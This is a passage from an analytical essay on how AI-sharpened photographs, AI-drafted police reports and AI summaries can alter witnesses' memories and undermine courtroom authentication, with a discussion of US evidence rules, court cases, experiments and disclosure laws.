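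Judges can also warn the jury. In England, when a case depends on a disputed identification, the judge tells jurors that a mistaken witness can be convincing. In 2012, New Jersey introduced more detailed instructions, which explain that memory does not work like a video recording and let jurors consider whether photographs or news reports influenced an identification. These warnings cover mistakes about who was there, so a judge might not think to give one when the dispute is about what a man was holding.

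Jury instructions may also make jurors more sceptical of all eyewitnesses without helping them recognise which ones are mistaken. In a 2015 experiment with mock jurors, Athan Papailiou, David Yokum and Christopher Robertson found that the New Jersey instruction made people less willing to convict whether the identification evidence was weak or strong.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend adding AI-detection tools to the systems courts use to handle evidence, to keep out altered pictures. These tools, like the rules on admitting photographs, work only on pictures that someone presents to the court. In the bar case, the sharpened frame can affect the verdict even if neither side presents it, because the witness tells the jury about the pistol.

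## Photographs as evidence in court

If the prosecutor in the bar case wants the jury to see the sharpened frame, they must first authenticate it, which means showing the court that it is what the prosecutor says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs this step in US federal courts. Lawyers usually authenticate a photograph by asking a witness whether it fairly shows the scene. The court may therefore be relying on a memory already altered by the picture.

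### Two ways to authenticate a photograph

Under Rule 901(b)(1), a witness with knowledge can testify that a photograph is what the party says it is. The lawyer shows the witness the photograph and asks whether it fairly and accurately shows the place as it was at the time. Anyone who saw the place at that time can answer, even someone who didn't take the photograph and knows nothing about the camera.

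When nobody saw what a camera recorded, as with a security camera in an empty warehouse, Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party describe the process that made the picture and show that it "produces an accurate result". An employee might explain how the system records, how it sets its clock and who exported the footage. This method doesn't depend on anyone's memory of the scene, but evidence that a phone's camera works properly is little help with a picture that the phone's owner edited afterwards. The National Law Review notes that a party can also point to the item's distinctive characteristics, or have an expert or the jury compare it with one already authenticated.

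A party offering a photograph doesn't have to convince the judge that it is genuine. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, calls the standard low in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). It requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is, and the judge can then let the jury decide. Capra (2024), the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, warned that under these "mild standards" a court could admit a deepfake, the jury could fail to recognize it, and the trial could reach the wrong result.

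There is also a debate about whether to abolish Rule 901(b)(9), because its wording confuses authenticity with reliability. A picture can be the authentic output of software that produces inaccurate images. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* cites a warning from the committee's reporter that abolition could cause problems for simple machine-made evidence. Abolition could also lead some parties to rely on witnesses' memories again.

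### Refreshing a witness's memory

A photograph can also affect testimony without becoming evidence. If a witness can't remember something, a lawyer may show them a photograph, take it away and ask the question again. The witness is then supposed to testify from a revived memory. Because the photograph is only a prompt, the lawyer doesn't have to authenticate it. In *United States v. Rappy* (1946), Judge Learned Hand wrote that anything may revive a memory, including a song, a scent, a photograph and "even a past statement known to be false".

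Rule 612 provides some protection by letting the opposing side inspect a writing that a witness uses to refresh their memory while testifying, question the witness about it and show the jury the relevant parts. If the witness used the writing before testifying, the opposing side gets these rights only when the judge decides that justice requires it. The rule applies to writings, so a lawyer who wants to see a photograph may have to argue that it counts as one. The rule is even less likely to cover a picture that the witness came across on Instagram months earlier, since the witness wasn't using it to prepare to testify.

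Showing a witness a photograph to refresh their memory assumes that the memory still exists and only needs a cue. But a witness who looks at an AI-sharpened frame and says "now I remember, it was a pistol" may have recovered a memory or formed a new one from the image. Neither the witness nor the judge can reliably tell which. It helps if the lawyer first asks for everything the witness can remember unaided, because the transcript then shows which details the witness added only after seeing the picture.

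### The circularity argument

The problem with asking a witness to vouch for a photograph can be set out as an argument:

1. The court admits the photograph because a witness says that it fairly shows the scene.
2. The witness judges this by comparing the photograph with a memory of the scene.
3. The witness saw the photograph, or a copy of it, before testifying, and it may have changed that memory.
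4. If it did, the witness is comparing the photograph with a memory that comes partly from the photograph.
5. The witness's approval is then not independent evidence that the photograph is accurate.

The second premise doesn't always hold. A witness may recognise the street and say yes without comparing any details, which makes the approval weak for a different reason. The third premise needs evidence, and the MIT picture experiment provides some. It matters less here whether altered pictures change memories or only answers, because a witness who never noticed what the man was holding and fills the gap from the photograph can't independently confirm that detail either.

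The committee has noticed a related problem. According to a draft note in Furman's report, a person with "knowledge" may well mistake a deepfake for the real thing. That witness might catch the mistake by examining the picture more closely, but this won't help a witness whose memory has changed to match the picture.

The conclusion is also easy to overstate. A witness whose memory comes partly from a photograph would still reject a picture of the wrong street, so the useful question is how much weight the witness's approval of a photograph deserves.

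### A calculation from the experiment

When a dispute is about one detail, such as whether a chair in a photograph was empty, a witness's confirmation is useful to the extent that witnesses confirm faithful details more often than altered ones. Dividing the confirmation rate for faithful details by the rate for altered ones gives the factor by which a confirmation multiplies the odds that the detail is faithful.

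In the control group of Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 66% of answers about the original details were right and 19% were wrong. The illustration uses 66% as the rate at which witnesses confirm a faithful detail and 19% as the rate at which they wrongly confirm an altered one. For witnesses who have already seen the altered version, it replaces the 19% with the error rates of the groups that saw edited pictures. The last column is for a jury that initially thinks the detail is equally likely to be faithful or altered.

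| If the detail was altered, the witness had already seen | Confirm a faithful detail | Wrongly confirm an altered one | Factor | Chance that a confirmed detail is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered version | 66% | 19% | 3.5 | 78% |
| The edited still | 66% | 31% | 2.1 | 68% |
| A video of the edited picture | 66% | 39% | 1.7 | 63% |

If the jury already has good reason to think the detail is 90% likely to be faithful, a confirmation raises that to about 97% with the first factor and 95% with the second. The difference between the factors matters mainly when there is already some doubt about the photograph.

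These rates are only a rough guide to real witnesses. The test masked the detail in question, but a witness in court can see the empty chair in the photograph. That probably makes both correct and incorrect confirmations more common. The usual courtroom question probably does too, because it is about the whole picture and doesn't direct attention to the chair.

The factor of 3.5 is also probably too high, because the control group saw the accurate pictures a second time. If this helped them as much as it did in the trauma-film study (1.7 times the odds of a right answer), then without it they would have given about 53% right answers. They would have given about 26% wrong answers, assuming wrong and "unsure" answers kept their proportions. The factor would then be about 2.0, slightly below the figure for witnesses who had seen the picture.

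On those assumptions, earlier exposure would hardly change the average evidential value of a confirmation, because accurate pictures would help witnesses about as much as altered ones misled them. The adjustment uses a number from a very different experiment, so it can't settle the matter. But the figure of 2.1 is better supported because it comes from comparing people who had all seen a picture again, and the fall from 3.5 may be partly or wholly an artefact of the control group. A confirmation from a witness who has seen the picture is still fairly weak evidence about a disputed detail.

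### Replies to the argument

Jurors may count the same evidence twice when a witness's description came from the photograph. If such a witness describes a pistol, a juror who then sees a pistol in the photograph may treat the two as separate pieces of evidence. A defender of the current rules could say that authentication was never meant to prove a photograph accurate, that the threshold is low on purpose, and that a reasonable jury could accept a picture on testimony that only doubles the odds. This is a good argument against excluding every photograph that a witness has seen before, but it doesn't address double counting.

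Courts can also look beyond the witness. A photo's metadata, which records details such as the time and the device, doesn't change when someone looks at the picture. But it can be missing or wrong, and there are separate questions about signed files. Other people who were there can help, provided they haven't all seen the same edit. Using the table's figures, two independent confirmations with a factor of 3.5 each would multiply the odds by about 12. Two witnesses who had both seen the edited still image would multiply the odds by about 4.4 if their mistakes were unrelated, and by as little as 2.1 if they always made the same mistake.

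Lawyers also choose their witnesses. Suppose five bystanders have seen the edited still, and each has a 31% chance of wrongly confirming the altered detail. If their mistakes are unrelated, there is about an 85% chance that at least one will confirm it, and a lawyer will want to call that witness. Even at the 19% rate, the chance is 65%. A jury that hears from this witness and never learns about the other four will give the confirmation much more weight than it deserves.

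Cross-examination can show a jury how little weight a witness's approval of a photograph deserves, if the opposing lawyer knows that she saw the picture before testifying and can ask what she remembered before she saw it. The rules leave this questioning to the lawyers. If nobody kept an early account or the original photograph, cross-examination may only show the jury a sincere witness who agrees with the picture.

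### Enhancement and alteration

Courts have long accepted some changes to photographs, such as brightening a dark picture or enlarging part of it. These changes are enhancement in the ordinary sense because they can make recorded information easier to see, whereas alteration changes what the picture shows. AI sharpening is usually marketed as enhancement, but it is also alteration when it invents detail, as in the frame of Alex Pretti.

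In *Washington v. Puloka*, the defendant faced three counts of murder over a 2021 shooting that a bystander had filmed on a smartphone. The unaltered ten-second video was already in evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. The defence also wanted to show the jury a version its expert had sharpened with Topaz Labs software, because the original was blurred and blocky. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video in Des Moines sports bar triple* reports that the expert had enhanced seven videos in all. He had worked with video since 1993 but had no forensic training.

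In 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough refused to admit the AI-sharpened video. Washington's courts use the Frye test, which requires a novel scientific technique to be generally accepted by the relevant experts, and he found that this one was not. Gizmodo quotes him as writing that the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He also expected the video to cause "a muddling of eyewitness testimony".

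*Puloka* was a relatively easy case because the defence had openly described the video as AI-enhanced and the judge could compare it with the original. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) discusses it alongside the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin, where the defence objected to prosecutors enlarging a video on an iPad because the software might add to the picture. The law firm complains that courts are improvising without a uniform standard. Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, but it usually calculates them from neighbouring ones, which can blur or distort an edge but is unlikely to produce a convincing object such as a handgun. A judge can therefore usefully check whether the disputed detail is visible, however faintly, in the original. If it appears only in the processed version, the software may have added it.

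In the other case, which never reached a court, police unintentionally altered the evidence shown in a photograph. In June 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, seized drugs from a home and posted a photograph of them on Facebook. Womack reports in *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media* that an officer had asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to the photograph. The software added the badge but also changed other parts of the picture, and viewers noticed gibberish on the drug packaging.

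The department first vouched for the photograph, telling the public that the packaging was weird but was "legitimately what was located and seized by officers", according to Latin Times' *Maine Police Insist AI Photo of Drugs Seized in Bust*. Two days after the post, it admitted the mistake. "None of us caught it or realized it," the police wrote in a statement that KEYT quotes. The Maine Wire (2025) published the unaltered photograph, in which the text on the packaging is readable.

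A police department whose officers had seized the drugs confirmed, apparently in good faith, that an altered picture was accurate, which is very close to what a witness does under Rule 901(b)(1). The incident doesn't show that the picture had changed anyone's memory. The police explained that they often see gibberish on drug packaging and had assumed this was another example, and whoever wrote the post may never have seen the packages. The department's assurance was wrong, and it took the original photograph to settle the question.

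### Proposed Rules 707 and 901(c)

The Advisory Committee has drafted two rules on AI evidence, and neither is in force. Proposed Rule 707 covers output that is acknowledged to be AI-generated and would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, such as a program's judgment that two works of art are similar. A party offering such output without an expert would have to show that it meets the standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The revised text in Furman's report would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence. The rule might apply to an AI-sharpened frame offered as proof that a dark blur was a pistol, because the frame resembles an expert opinion about the blur. The committee's examples don't include a sharpened frame, however.

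Under the draft deepfake amendment, Rule 901(c), a party who objects that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it does, the party offering the item must show that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough to meet this standard.

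This would partly answer the circularity argument, but only once somebody has evidence of fabrication. In the Westbrook case, the gibberish would probably have been enough to start an inquiry. But the café photograph in which a phone replaced a man with an empty chair might contain no visible flaw. If the original is gone and the owner sincerely remembers an empty chair, the other side has little evidence of fabrication to present, and the owner's word is still enough to authenticate the picture.

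The draft note also addresses lawyers who try to cast doubt on all digital evidence. It cites *United States v. Peterson*, in which an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. A lawyer who wanted to tell a jury about the MIT experiment could expect a similar objection if there were no sign that the photograph in question had been altered.

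The committee published Rule 707 for comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026, the committee revised the text but decided not to republish it for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

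Rule 901(c) has not got even that far. The committee is keeping the draft in reserve because courts have seen so few deepfake disputes. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* reports that only fifteen federal judges in a survey said they had dealt with one, though a majority favoured a rule. Most of the judges would already give an unsupported claim of "deepfake" no weight, according to Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, so the draft's first step largely matches what they do now.

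A count of known disputes omits fakes that nobody noticed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings, and a person was indicted for something that never happened. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why on the docket. The fabrication was revealed in open court only at the informant's sentencing, and the rule-makers learned of it because one judge mentioned it in the survey. The case shows that convincing fakes can lead to an indictment before anyone tests them, though nobody has established that the informant used AI.

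According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee planned to hear from technical and legal experts on both drafts at an October 2026 symposium on whether the rules are needed. That month, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could pose a challenge to US courts. The warnings don't seem to have sped up the rulemaking. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

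### Canada's approach

The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance for judges on AI and deepfake evidence is not binding and creates no new law, according to a summary by the lawyer Lee (*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, 31 October 2026). The guidance applies existing principles, such as authentication, chain of custody (the record of who has held an item) and cross-examination, to the risks that fakes will pass as genuine and that people will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

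Under the guidance, a judge should decide a claim of fabrication on the rest of the evidence, without dismissing it outright or accepting it merely because the technology exists. One of its examples is *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

Canadian law also already handles harmless edits sensibly. In *R. v. Bulldog* (2015), the Alberta Court of Appeal held that prosecutors did not have to prove a recording was unaltered, as long as it was a substantially accurate and fair representation. By that standard, adding a badge to the Westbrook photograph would not have mattered, but changing the packaging could have.

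Other evidence is most useful for resolving a dispute over a picture when it doesn't come from that picture. An officer's notes can be a check on body-camera footage if the officer wrote them before watching it. If the officer watched first, the notes may agree with the footage because it influenced the officer's memory, just as a photograph can influence a witness's memory.

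## Incident reports written by AI

Some police officers now read a software-written account of an incident without first writing their own. They correct the draft and sign it. The department relies on the officer's memory to catch the software's mistakes. But the draft is post-event information, and a wrong detail in it can change that memory.

An edited photograph poses the same problem for a viewer who was at the scene, but a report can go wrong in more ways because it goes beyond what was visible to state who said what, what happened first and why people acted as they did.

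### From the body camera to the witness stand

Hundreds of American police departments use Draft One, a tool from the body-camera maker Axon, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and writes a narrative, which the officer edits and approves. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, the legal scholar Ferguson (2025) writes that officers "fill in the blanks of a few facts". During a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers there wrote as little as 10% of the narrative themselves. Jones (2026) reports in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that a small but growing number of departments in the state have turned to such tools. The Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution.

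Other products rely more on the officer. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes some that have officers type in the facts and others that interview them aloud. Some tools that work from recordings analyse video as well as sound.

AI transcription often attributes words in body-camera recordings to the wrong speaker, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026), so a report on a domestic dispute could attribute the victim's words to the suspect. Background noise can also cause mistakes. In Utah, a film was playing during an incident, and the resulting report reportedly said the officer had turned into a frog.

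The software can also make errors when it writes the narrative. In a Carnegie Mellon University test that the Federation describes, the input recorded that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility but gave no reason. The software wrote that the victim had refused to go. Fradella and White recount an Australian test on a past case in which Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman said there were "no threats or anything like that".

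The invented refusal is more dangerous than the frog. Any officer will notice the frog, but the refusal is plausible, and the officer may never have known why the victim stayed.

A draft made from audio also leaves out whatever nobody said aloud, such as a broken lamp that the officer noticed but didn't mention. Video analysis could fill some of these gaps, but it can also miss things. In one of four cases, the models that Princeton researchers tested could not identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026).

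The Federation notes that officers testifying about something that happened months or years ago typically rely on the report for the details. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 803(5), if a witness can no longer remember an event well enough to testify fully, a lawyer may have the witness's own record read to the jury. The witness must have made or adopted the record while the memory was fresh, and an officer who signs an AI draft has arguably adopted it.

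Lawyers also judge the officer's testimony against the report, so an officer who repeats its mistakes at trial will seem consistent, like the witness outside the bar. But nearly all criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account of what happened, and nobody cross-examines the officer.

### A stop sign, a yield sign and a missing collision

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied how often AI describes an event wrongly and how a wrong description affects people who saw the event. Reporters covered this study from Georgetown University and the University of Washington alongside the MIT work.

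SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. The clips differ only in whether the car approaches a stop sign or a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, for a total of 20 summaries. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, with no speculation.

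On average, the summaries left out about ten of the 19 details that the researchers had classed as central (51.6%). Only one of the 20 summaries mentioned that the car hit the pedestrian. Every summary contained at least seven mistakes, and 60% added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra vehicles.

These numbers are alarming, but they come from practically a single scene. Asking a model about the same clip five times is not five independent tests, because a model that misses the collision once will probably miss it again. Flash-Lite is also the lightweight version of a 2025 model. The two models described what a video showed, whereas Draft One works from audio, and after a real collision somebody would almost certainly say aloud that a car had hit a man.

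In the second part, people watched one of the clips, read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later, and then answered 12 questions about the video. News reports give the number of participants as either 331 or 328 because the count fell between stages of the study. According to Medical Insider's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), a Russian report on the study, 360 people began, 331 finished both sessions and 328 remained after attention checks. The results are for those 328.

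The researchers took text from ChatGPT and altered it so that half the summaries named the wrong sign. The experiment therefore tests how an error affects readers, not how often AI's own errors mislead them.

Among people who read a summary with the right sign, 83.6% chose the correct sign on the test, compared with 44.8% of those who read a summary with the wrong one. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% range for this gap of 39 percentage points is roughly 29 to 48. Telling people that AI had written the summary made no significant difference. Participants answered 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly on average, so they had not forgotten the clip as a whole.

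As in the MIT experiment, the comparison is between a helpful second account and a misleading one. If nobody deliberately contradicted the summary, the gap in accuracy between the two versions means that about 39% of participants chose whichever sign the summary named. The other 61% were right about 73% of the time, whichever version they read. If the first group would have done equally well without a summary, the misleading text lowered overall accuracy from 73% to 45%. If they would only have been guessing, it lowered overall accuracy from 64% to 45%. Both drops are considerable but smaller than the gap between the two versions.

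SmarterArticles writes that a wrong summary can "overwrite" a memory. The test can't show this because it let people choose only between the two signs. As McCloskey and Zaragoza objected in 1985, a person could remember the right sign and still choose the wrong one because they trusted what they were told. The police report contains the same error either way, but the distinction matters at trial, where an officer who only deferred to the draft might still recall the stop sign if a lawyer asks.

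The two parts of the study are also less closely connected than SmarterArticles suggests when it argues that the first part showed errors "of exactly this kind" to be routine. 65% of the summaries did misstate something central. But the most striking failure was an omission, and the experiment did not test whether leaving a collision out of a summary makes people forget it. An officer who had watched a car hit someone would presumably notice that the draft didn't mention it.

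Timing probably matters too. In the 1978 slide experiments by Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, on which the new study is modelled, misleading information distorted memory more when people received it just before the test than right after the event. Participants in the new study read the summary just before the test. An officer who reviews a draft at the end of a shift may be less vulnerable than those participants, but becomes more vulnerable when rereading the report before a trial.

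### Two safeguards for readers of police reports

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested an AI-written police report and two ways of limiting its harm. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained misinformation, then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident. The two safeguards were actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage of the incident.

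The misinformation impaired people's memory and influenced how they perceived the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. That second result is worrying for a tool used mainly by police officers. The journal abstract describes the safeguards as "largely effective", while a May 2026 conference abstract by the same team describes the protection only as "partial". Both descriptions can be true if the safeguards removed most but not all of the harm.

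The participants had only read about the incident, so they were more like a prosecutor or supervisor than the officer who was there. The study may overstate how much a report would mislead an officer, because two written accounts are easy to confuse, while an officer also remembers the hallway and the shouting. It may also overstate how well officers could find errors, because the participants had read a clear and accurate summary the day before, while an officer would have to check the report against the memory of a few chaotic minutes.

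### Whether human review works

Sim and colleagues conclude that AI's mistakes may distort the memories of the people expected to correct them. Spearing and colleagues found that people can largely avoid this distortion. The two results are compatible because the participants did different things. In the first study, people read a summary and then answered questions about the video, without correcting the summary at any point. In the second, the safeguards gave people either a reason to doubt the report or something to compare it with.

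But looking for errors is not enough. In another Carnegie Mellon experiment that the Federation describes, experienced police officers corrected prewritten reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of these errors, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text, and they were taking part in a university exercise. They might do better with training and their own names on the report, or worse if they had six more reports to finish before the end of a shift.

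The Carnegie Mellon team studied what officers corrected, and Spearing and colleagues studied what readers remembered. Nobody seems to have tested both corrections and memory in officers who had attended the incident.

Footage should be a better safeguard than memory, because reading a draft can't change a recording. An officer who checks a draft from memory can catch only the errors that the memory still contradicts. But people can misremember footage too. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) examined what happens when an officer's report and the body-camera footage disagree, and according to Discover's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled*, false police reports can make people remember things in such footage that were never there. An officer should therefore check the draft against the footage line by line, with both on the screen, instead of watching the footage once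 and then relying on memory.

Some checks don't depend on the individual officer. One Axon product inserts deliberate errors into drafts to see whether officers remove them. The Federation doubts that this works well, because the planted errors are unlike those AI tends to make. Police in Boulder, Colorado, tried a monthly audit that compared AI-generated reports with the video. Such an audit can find errors that the officer has come to believe.

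### The ACLU's objection

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counts the contamination of officers' memories among several problems with AI report-writing tools that it calls "not even theoretically solvable". Its objection applies most strongly to tools that work from the recording alone, because they leave no opportunity to record an officer's subjective experience before AI-generated text influences it.

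Draft One works this way, but departments could change the order. An officer could dictate a short account before opening the draft, which would give lawyers the same kind of early record that police try to get from other witnesses. It would also preserve things that no camera records, such as why the officer thought a man was reaching for a weapon. This could solve at least part of the problem, but the officer would be doing some of the work that the software was supposed to save.

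Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse to accept reports written with AI, according to the R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026). They argue that the technology makes it harder to separate what the software wrote from an officer's testimony. A memo from their office describes an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The Federation points out that defence lawyers could bring up such an error for years, whenever the officer who signed the report testifies.

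### The case for the tools

Police departments want AI to draft reports mainly to save time. Officers spend up to 40% of their time writing reports, according to *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), which presents a drafting system with safeguards meant to ensure that officers review the text. In a survey that the Federation cites, 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports. Many departments also can't fill their vacancies. Some vendors have claimed that AI cuts report-writing time by 80% to 90%.

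Independent evidence does not support claims of that size. In 2024, researchers at the University of South Carolina ran a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports and found no time savings. R Street attributes this to the time officers spent checking the software's output. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reported that police in Anchorage, Alaska, decided not to keep Draft One after a three-month trial. If checking uses up the savings, a department that saves a lot of time should ask whether its officers are still checking the output.

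According to the ACLU, the South Carolina team also tested quality by having 92 senior officers rate 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers could not tell which reports were AI-assisted, but they rated those as less accurate, enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the accuracy ratings measured how accurate a report seemed, and the result (p = 0.038) would not be significant after a strict correction for the five qualities the officers rated. Still, the overall ratings showed no reliable improvement from AI assistance.

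A better argument for the tools is that officers' memories are unreliable too. Under stress, people can miss something their own camera clearly records, and a recording preserves someone's exact words better than an officer who writes them down hours later. An accurate draft can also improve memory. By the rough calculation above, the accurate summary raised the share of correct answers about the sign to 84%, from between 64% and 73%. On those figures, a summary would do more harm than good on average only if it got more than a quarter of such details wrong.

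But an average is a poor guide to a criminal case. Lawyers can discover an officer's own memory error by comparing the report with a transcript or a partner's account. An error the officer absorbs from the draft is harder to catch, because the transcript may contain the same mistake, and the officer's report, memory and testimony will all match it.

### Disclosure laws in Utah and California

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI and to put a disclaimer on any report written wholly or partly with it. The law took effect on 7 May 2025, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180 (Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence)*. The report's author must also certify it. In the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 205*, a 2026 bill on the same subject, the certification is that the author "has read and reviewed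 the report or record for accuracy".

Utah already had a disclosure law in force when California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, although Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* called California the first state to require disclosure. California's law is more demanding. According to LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), every page of an AI-assisted report must name the program and state that AI wrote the report fully or in part. The officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as the final report, along with an audit trail showing who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

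In both states, the officer's signature is supposed to guarantee that the report is accurate. Officers who sign without reading risk discipline or embarrassment, but an officer who has come to remember events as the draft describes them can honestly sign a report that is wrong.

The saved draft is more useful. The digital-rights group EFF points out that it lets judges and defence lawyers see which parts of the report the officer wrote and which the software wrote. If the draft has a yield sign and the final report has a stop sign, the lawyer knows that the officer corrected that line. If both have a yield sign, the officer may have seen one, may not have checked, or may remember one only because the draft mentioned it. California defines the first draft as the text "produced solely by AI", and neither state requires officers to record what they remember before they read it. The lawyer has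 to check the footage to find out which sign was there, but the camera may never have faced it.

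## Labels and warnings

California requires a notice on every page of an AI-assisted police report, and Samsung puts a visible watermark on pictures edited with its AI tools. These labels accurately inform viewers that AI made or changed something, but whether they also protect viewers' memory depends largely on how specific the labels are.

### Three messages a label can carry

Suppose AI has added a smile to a photo of a bride who was not smiling. A label on the edited photo could carry any of three messages.

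| Message | Example | What it lets a viewer do later, if remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody used AI | "AI-enhanced image" | Treat the whole picture with caution |
| AI changed this detail | "AI changed the bride's expression" | Disregard the smile and trust the rest |
| The original showed this | The unedited picture next to the edited one | Say how the bride really looked |

People who remember a smile still have to work out where they saw it. BBC Science Focus' *AI has probably already faked one of your memories* compares the record of a memory's source to a tag that can easily fade while other parts of the memory persist. The notice "AI-enhanced image" adds a little information to that tag. It helps a wedding guest a year later only if the guest noticed it, stored it with the smile, and recalls it when asked about the bride. Otherwise, the guest may remember the smile without the warning.

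Longreads describes a man named Deutsch, who has worked in animation and augmented reality for 20 years. He used Sora to make a video of himself climbing Mount Rushmore and watched it several times. Weeks later he was having trouble with his memory. This is only an anecdote, but he didn't need a label to tell him the video was AI-generated, because he had made it himself.

A label saying that a photo was edited with AI is of limited help to someone who attended the event, even if they remember the label perfectly. Most of the picture is still accurate, so they can either disregard all of it and lose many true details, or accept all of it, including a smile that the edit added.

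Naming the changed detail avoids this problem. Sometimes it also reveals the original detail, since a bride whose smile came from AI was presumably not smiling. But if AI has repainted a green car blue, a viewer who has forgotten the green learns only that the car wasn't blue. The original picture would show the viewer that it was green. It also repeats the true detail, which probably helped the control group in the MIT experiment, and people can look at it when the question comes up instead of relying on memory. However, showing both versions also repeats the false detail.

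### What the MIT experiment shows about labels

Pataranutaporn and colleagues included the label "AI-enhanced image" in their experiment partly to test whether it works. Edited pictures raised errors despite the label, so it does not fully prevent the effect. It might still have prevented some errors, but the results can't show this because all four groups saw the label. Testing it would have required a group that saw the edited pictures without a label.

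The published results do not show whether the label reduced errors, increased them or had no effect. The group that saw labelled, edited stills averaged 3.77 wrong answers out of 12, which was 1.5 more than the control group. Suppose another group had seen the same stills without a label, and that the label made no difference to people who saw unedited pictures. If the unlabelled group had averaged 5.3 wrong answers, the label would have halved the increase in errors over the control group. If it had averaged 3.8, the label would have had no effect. If it had averaged 3, the label would have increased errors, perhaps because viewers took "enhanced" as a recommendation.

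The researchers write in their discussion that false memories increased "despite these labels" and that this agrees with earlier findings that passive labels may not be enough. That is right if "enough" means complete protection, but a reader could easily conclude that the labels had no effect, which the experiment can't show.

The label was also weak. The instructions had led participants to expect a filter, and the word "enhanced" didn't suggest that objects might have changed either. The same label appeared on all 24 pictures, although the researchers had edited the content of 12 at most. Even someone who believed the label couldn't tell which pictures contained false details or what those details were. In the control group, it appeared on 24 unedited pictures.

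A better experiment would mix edited and unedited pictures and randomly assign people to see the edited ones with no label, a general notice, a notice naming the change, or the original alongside. It would test some people immediately and others weeks later, when they might have forgotten the label.

### Labels that make viewers stop and reflect

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people absorb plausible details into memory automatically, even when they know a picture has been edited. They therefore suggest making labels more noticeable, prompting viewers to consider whether a picture is accurate or authentic, and repeating reminders while people use the material.

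In support, they cite research in which prompts to think about accuracy made people less likely to share misinformation on social media. But people decide whether to share a post within seconds of seeing it. Someone could decline to share a doubtful picture and still remember its contents as fact a month later.

A 1982 experiment supports the proposal more directly. Edith Greene, Marlene Flynn and Elizabeth Loftus found that people resisted misleading information better if they were warned immediately before reading it. They also read more slowly, which suggests that they were checking the text against what they remembered. A label that makes people check a picture against their memory could help for the same reason.

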